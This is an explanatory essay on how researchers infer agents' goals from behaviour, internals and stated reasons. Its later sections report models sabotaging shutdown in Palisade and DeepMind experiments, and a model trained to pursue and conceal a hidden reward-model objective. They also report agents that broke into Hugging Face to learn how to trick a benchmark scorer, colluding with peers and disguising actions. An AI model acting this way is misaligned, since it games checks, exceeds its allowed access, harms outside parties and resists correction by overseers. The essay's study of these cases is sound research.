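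Starace and Soule trained one neural network to recognise the motivation and another to recognise the outlook, using 10,338 games with about 1.2 million steps in total. On games held back for testing, the motivation network was right 98 to 100 per cent of the time. The best outlook network was right 34 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for random guessing.

Starace and Soule also report the mutual information between the true profile and the network's answer, which was 1.95 bits out of a possible 2 for motivations and 0.52 bits out of 3.17 for outlooks. Since the answers are computed from behaviour, the data-processing inequality makes these figures lower limits on the information the behaviour contains. The record of a game could hold much more than 0.52 bits about the character's outlook that the network failed to find. Changing the type of network had already raised accuracy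 from 24 to 34 per cent. They acknowledge that their experiments can't show how much of the missing information is absent from the behaviour.

The near-perfect result for motivations is consistent with the proofs that behaviour leaves goals undetermined. Those proofs concern every possible reward function, whereas the network had to choose among four known motivations that the researchers had designed the game to tell apart. For instance, a wealth-seeking character earns full marks for taking a heavy golden idol, while a speed-seeking character earns full marks for leaving it behind. The instructions were also blunt, telling wealth-seekers that they must have anything of value. Starace and Soule also kept only games in which the character earned at least 70 per cent of the points available for acting in line with its profile, which excluded characters whose behaviour didn't reflect their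 instructions.

The network could also read questions that the characters asked about each room, such as whether they could tell what a sceptre was worth. The questions probably aren't the main reason for its success, because earlier versions without them were already right more than 99 per cent of the time.

A character might collect treasure because it wants to be rich, because it enjoys picking things up, or because it believes that treasure opens the exit. If characters with these three reasons behaved alike in the dungeon, the network would classify them all as "wealth". That would match the label, which records the instruction given to the language model, but the network would not have distinguished their goals.

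### Why moral outlooks were harder

Different moral outlooks often lead to the same action. A character might help a stranger out of duty, out of compassion, to follow the rules or to keep things in balance, and each reason fits a different outlook. Harming or betraying someone fits fewer outlooks. The network accordingly recognised chaotic evil characters 59 per cent of the time but lawful neutral ones only 23 per cent. It tended to label unclear cases "true neutral", and only 23 per cent of its "true neutral" labels were correct.

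Part of this overlap comes from the game's design. Similar outlooks can receive identical scores for every response to an encounter, so the scoring gives characters with those outlooks no reason to act differently there. Increasing the share of rooms with a moral choice from 30 to 81 per cent raised an earlier type of network's accuracy only from 19 to 23 per cent, and adding the characters' questions did not raise it further.

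It is also unclear how far the characters acted on their assigned outlooks. In one of Starace and Soule's examples, a prison warden offers a chaotic evil character the chance to abuse prisoners, and the character reports the warden to the authorities. The scoring system gave this 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the profile. Starace and Soule think Llama's safety training probably explains such behaviour. If an instruction has little effect on what a character does, no decoder could recover it from the game, so the 34 per cent may partly reflect how weakly the instructions influenced the characters.

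### The same goals played by another model

Starace and Soule then gave the same 36 profiles to three other language models and ran the trained networks on the new games without further training.

| Language model playing the characters | Motivation correct | Moral outlook correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (used for training) | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 22% |
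| Llama 3.3-70B | 64% | 11% |

Starace and Soule say that accuracy for outlooks fell to chance level. That is true for Llama 3.3-70B, where the network answered "lawful good" for 99 per cent of games. But accuracy for Mistral was 22 per cent, about twice the 11 per cent expected from guessing.

When inferring motivations, the networks recognised nearly every wealth-seeker in the new games, but only 6 to 21 per cent of safety-seekers. The wealth figures may overstate the networks' ability, since a network that defaulted to "wealth" in uncertain cases would also recognise every wealth-seeker.

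The new games may contain just as much information about the characters' goals as the old ones. Another language model rated Llama 3.3-70B about as faithful to its characters as the other models, based on only 12 examples from each. But Llama 3.3-70B's questions averaged 40 words, compared with 14 in the training games. The networks had learned how one language model expresses each motivation, and this did not carry over well to another model. Starace and Soule did not retrain the networks on the new games, so we don't know how accurate they could have become.

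Someone using such a network to monitor a new agent would get no warning of the problem. The network would keep giving answers from its list, and the user could find out that many were wrong only by comparing them with labels for the new agent's goals.

### How much a list of actions reveals

A complicated representation may also add little to a simple description of the behaviour. *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses part of an episode of everyday activity to predict the person's goal and the rest of the episode. There are eight possible goals, such as a morning routine or office work. An episode contains about seven actions, such as yawning or putting on a jacket.

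The system combines features from video and other sensors with the correct name of each action so far. For comparison, Soleimani and colleagues trained a probe, here a linear classifier, on the action names alone.

| Share of the episode visible | Probe on action names (macro-F1) | Full system (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67.7% | 67.2% |
| 50% | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| 75% | 82.1% | 81.4% |

The two columns use different measures. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the eight goals, while accuracy is the share of episodes whose goal was identified correctly. They should be roughly comparable because the goals are almost equally common, but a one-point difference in either direction means little. Soleimani and colleagues describe the full system as clearly better from the halfway point on, but these figures don't support that.

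At the halfway point, a small neural network that was given only the number of times each action had occurred, not their order, identified the right goal in 77.3 per cent of episodes, compared with 77.5 per cent for the full system. The full system was better at predicting the next action, with 38.6 per cent correct compared with 34.9 per cent. The order of actions helps to predict what someone will do next, but it seems to add almost nothing about their goal in these episodes.

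Counting the actions in an episode reveals its goal partly because of how the researchers made the episodes. They assembled 15,002 episodes from short clips of people performing single actions, choosing the actions to fit a goal such as a morning routine. The people in the clips weren't pursuing these goals, so each goal is a name for a certain mixture of actions. When people pursue real goals, the order and manner of their actions might carry more information about the goal, or their choice of actions might carry less.

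People also supplied the action names by labelling the clips. When Soleimani and colleagues replaced these names with the guesses of a recognition network, which were right 82 per cent of the time, the full system's accuracy at naming the goal fell from 77.5 to 67.3 per cent. Random errors in 20 per cent of the names reduced it only to 73.5 per cent. The recognition network tended to confuse actions that look alike, and several such mistakes in one episode could point to the wrong goal.

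### Familiar actions in a new combination

Some groups of actions can serve more than one goal. Soleimani and colleagues removed some pairings of an action group with a goal from the training data, then tested the system on episodes that contained them. For example, if people in the training episodes get dressed only as part of a morning routine, a decoder would learn to treat dressing as a sign of that routine. It would then infer the wrong goal when someone dresses to go out in the evening.

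On the new combinations, the full system's accuracy at identifying the goal fell from 77.5 to 53.9 per cent. The accuracy of the network that only counted actions fell by a similar amount, from 77.3 to 53.1 per cent. But the full system still predicted the next action about as well as before, with the true action among its top five predictions in 81.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 81.5 per cent on familiar combinations. Actions still followed one another in the usual way, so the system could predict them even when it got the goal wrong.

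Soleimani and colleagues also added a filter to keep the system's predictions consistent with one another. Once the system has chosen a goal, the filter removes every future action that doesn't belong to it. This improved predictions on average, but it can't correct a wrong goal. In one episode, a person in a morning routine had opened a bottle, made a phone call, yawned and stretched, and was about to put on a jacket. The full system and a simpler network both misclassified the routine as office work. The simpler network still predicted that the person would get dressed next, but the full system's filter ruled this out because dressing doesn't belong to office work.

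## Do an agent's internals or stated reasons reveal its goals?

Two agents that behave identically may compute their behaviour differently, so looking inside them can provide evidence that no record of their behaviour contains. Suppose the two agents in the corridor are robots, and both press "left" 88 per cent of the time. The first looks up where each button leads on a stored map and favours the button that leads to room L. The second favours the left button whatever the map shows. An engineer who could read their programs would know which robot wants the room, without swapping the corridors.

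A third robot might store only the number 0.88, with nothing that corresponds to either goal. Its behaviour wouldn't reveal this, just as the presence of a world model in a policy doesn't show whether the agent uses it to plan.

Animals and neural networks don't have readable programs, so researchers need some idea of what a goal would look like inside them before they can look for one.

### Goals and the distinctions an agent draws

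One theory is that a goal determines which experiences an agent needs to tell apart. In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) define an experience as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Distributions that the agent ranks equally belong to the same "telic state". The states therefore follow from the goal, whereas in standard reinforcement learning a designer lists the states first and then attaches rewards to them.

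Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, give the example of someone with six possible routes to a park. If she only wants to reach the park, all six are equivalent and form one telic state. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass her favourite café form one telic state and the rest form another.

If the theory is right, the experiences that an agent's internals group together are evidence about its goal. But the grouping doesn't show which group the agent prefers, so it can't separate a goal from its opposite, which was also the problem with Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite pairs. A walker who is giving up coffee and wants to avoid the café groups the routes in the same way as one who wants to reach it, because reversing a ranking leaves its ties unchanged. An agent may also keep distinctions that don't matter to its current task,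 as transformers do when they track beliefs that have no effect on the next symbol.

The 2025 paper predicts that brain activity related to motivation will differ between two experiences only if the animal prefers one of them. It also predicts that brain activity for different movements with the same purpose, such as two ways of reaching for a button, will be more similar at higher levels of processing. Amir and colleagues call these predictions speculative.

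The 2023 paper applies the theory to rats, using records of their behaviour but not of their brain activity. Each rat sniffed an odour at a central port and then poked its nose into one of two wells to get sugar water. One odour meant that only the left well would deliver it, another that only the right would, and a third that either would. In each block of trials, one well delivered the sugar water sooner or delivered more of it. The better well changed between blocks, and nothing signalled which one it was.

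Amir and colleagues assumed that a rat scores its experience $h$ by

$$g(h)=\beta_1(N_{\text{big}}-N_{\text{small}})+\beta_2(N_{\text{short}}-N_{\text{long}})+\beta_3(N_{\text{right}}-N_{\text{left}})$$

where the $N$s count large and small amounts, short and long delays, and pokes to each side. For each rat, they chose the weights that gave its actual experience the highest average score per trial, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. Since the score is linear in the weights, the best weights are simply proportional to the average differences. A rat that had 20 more large than small amounts per 100 trials, 20 more short than long delays, and 10 more pokes to the right than to the left would get weights of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33.

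The method therefore assumes that a rat wants whatever it gets more of, even if it got more by chance. To allow for this, Amir and colleagues also fitted weights to simulated rats that were given the same odours and payouts but chose sides at random. The real rats had significantly larger weights than the simulated rats on amount and delay, but not on side. This is good evidence that the rats preferred to get more liquid and to get it sooner. It doesn't test whether they group their experiences as the theory says, which would require evidence from their brains.

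### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe can show that a network's activations contain a piece of information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose both robots in the corridor store a map, which the second uses only to find its way back to its charger. A probe would find the left button's destination in both. The engineer has to change the map to learn which robot's choice depends on that destination. If the edited map shows "left" leading to room R, the first robot will switch to favouring the right button, while the second will still favour the left.

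Such edits need controls. A random change of the same size should not have the same effect, so Balcells and colleagues also inserted random beliefs into their language models. An edit can also change behaviour directly, rather than through the information it was meant to change. If it happened to activate the part of the network that presses "right", the robot would press "right" whatever its goal. An edit that has no effect doesn't prove that the information is unused, since the network may hold a second copy.

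*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, applies this kind of test to a plan. They gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the activation patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model had planned the line around a last word it picked in advance, but this doesn't show what it was trying to achieve by writing the poem.

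### Is there a single right description of a goal?

Some philosophers doubt that there is a definite goal to find. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is directed towards a goal. In their view, a measurement shows only how well the system fits the model the observer has chosen for it.

Their main example is a mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese. It may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now, or claim it and eat it later. Each extra condition makes a slightly different goal, and no level of detail is obviously the right one. Probing makes this problem worse because training a probe requires examples labelled with goals, so researchers must list and define the goals beforehand.

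Looking inside the mouse might not reveal its goal, for two further reasons. First, different systems, or different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so a probe trained on one may fail on another. Second, part of the goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse could learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found that some brain cells in mice track progress through a task. A mouse might reach its goal by following that progress, without representing the goal separately.

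In their own experiment, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained linear and non-linear probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both types of probe did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, though they concede that the type of probe may be to blame. The experiment is weak evidence for their conclusion, because a network's weights determine everything it does and so must contain whatever distinguishes its behaviour on the two tasks. Running each network on a few examples from both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned. The result shows that raw weights are hard to probe for this information, and most research on language models probes activations instead.

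The objection about levels of description is weaker than it may seem, because an observer's choice of question about the mouse doesn't determine the answer. To find out whether the mouse wants cheese or something yellow, a researcher can put white cheese at one end of the maze and a yellow sponge at the other. If two descriptions of a goal predict different behaviour in some situation, an experiment can in principle separate them. If they never do, the choice between them doesn't matter for prediction. The example also supports looking inside the mouse, since a researcher who found that it tracks colour would predict that it goes to the sponge, while one who had only watched it eat cheese would not.

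The remaining problem is practical. If a goal can include or leave out each of 20 conditions, there are more than a million possible goals, too many to test them all. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the view that measures of goals are useful tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They would prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations, but that would only produce more behavioural evidence, with the same limits as the rest.

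### Finding a goal that someone planted

Investigators don't always need a list of candidate goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a goal and asked other researchers to find it. The goal was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. A reward model is a program that grades a language model's answers during training.

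Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases for these programs, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the language model on documents that described the biases, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. It also exploited others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a set of separate habits. Its behaviour on the rewarded biases alone could not have shown the difference. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the aim when asked.

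Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal or how it had been trained. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not. The successful teams combined several methods, including splitting activations into recognisable concepts, holding conversations designed to make the model reveal its goal, and searching the training documents.

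The training documents described the biases in plain words, which made the search easier than it would be for a goal nobody had written down. The experiment also can't show how much the internals contributed by themselves. But it shows that investigators can identify a goal they had not listed in advance, at least when someone has planted a definite one.

### What stated reasons add

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This text can mention goals and beliefs that the action alone wouldn't reveal, but it may leave out what determined the action. Levine warns that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. We therefore need to test stated reasons the same way as a probe's findings, by checking whether behaviour changes as the reasons imply when circumstances change.

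A dispute about why some models resisted shutdown shows how such a test can work. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 report by Palisade Research, describes language models working through maths problems when a message warned them that their machine would shut down if they asked for the next one. Some of them sabotaged the shutdown. They may have been trying to preserve themselves, or they may not have known whether the instruction to finish the problems took priority over the conflicting instruction to allow the shutdown.

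Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested these explanations in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They ran a similar experiment on the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each version of the instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next step was to ask for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown.

| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied |
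|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message appeared | 7% |
| In advance, that it must comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| In advance, that shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure overstates the resistance, because a model that first tried to submit its answers or save its work counted as non-compliant. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. When Gemini did not comply after the advance warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress. In 89 per cent of those runs, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

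The last row is the best evidence against self-preservation, because a model that wanted to keep running for its own sake would have had a reason to resist after the task as well as during it. The threat to wipe the model is less informative than it looks, because Google DeepMind's researchers made it only alongside the clearest instructions, which had already produced full compliance. A mild wish to survive could have been present but too weak to override them. Making the same threat with the instructions that produced 84 per cent compliance could have revealed such a wish. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that a mild preference is possible, and say that this test is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

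OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't end it, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's wording was less effective than theirs in their setting too. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, also reports that behaviour depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared. It links the resistance to unfinished tasks rather than to a wish to survive.

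A reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that this explanation is not reassuring, because a model that prevents its shutdown to finish a task has worked out that staying on is useful, which is true for almost any task. One of the researchers replied that the results show only a narrow version of this reasoning, tied to a task the model already had, and not a general tendency to preserve itself. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every row of the table. A model with no current task that resisted shutdown because it expected to get one later would fit the reader's description but not the researcher's.

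### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports OpenAI's early account that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

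The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Of roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board, about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the reason agents gave most often was to find out how the scorer worked. Some instead hoped to find solutions to particular tasks or gain access to shared systems.

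What the agents already knew supports this reading. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret code it was supposed to obtain by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Within hours of setting up the board, and well before the attack, the agents had worked out how to generate the code for any task. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible to solve in the intended way, so they would not have expected to find a proper solution to steal. But they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the code and fail them for cheating, so they still needed information about the scorer.

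That belief was false. According to METR, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they had. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that an agent's beliefs are correct. An observer who assumed this would have seen agents attack another company when they already had the right answers, and might have concluded that they wanted to break in for its own sake. The agents' written reasoning revealed the false belief that explained the attack.

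It is less clear how much the agents cared about one another's success. METR found that agents joined the attack partly from a general inclination to help their "peers", although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Some ended their own runs early to gather information about the scorer for the others. But one of these agents believed the scorer would fail it anyway, and reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Another agent, which still hoped to pass, abandoned a related experiment because it saw more than a 10 per cent risk of spoiling its own result. These two cases suggest that the agents put passing ahead of helping, but two agents out of 1,200 are too few to establish this.

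Levine says another AI agent, not a human, supplied the goal of hacking Hugging Face. This is compatible with METR's reading. The agents got the aim of passing the benchmark from their task, and they got the idea of attacking the site from one another.

The evidence has gaps. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself responsible for about 5 per cent of the activity by Greenblatt's estimate. The agents under investigation disguised actions in about 7 per cent of the records, although the disguises METR found were small tests, and the agents showed no sign of seeking to alter their written reasoning.

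The investigators also could not query the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. So they could not change what the model was told and see whether it behaved differently, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda had done with Gemini. If an agent had been told that the scorer checked only the code, and had then submitted the code and stopped, that would have been strong evidence for METR's account. If it had continued the attack, that would have shown that it had another goal as well.
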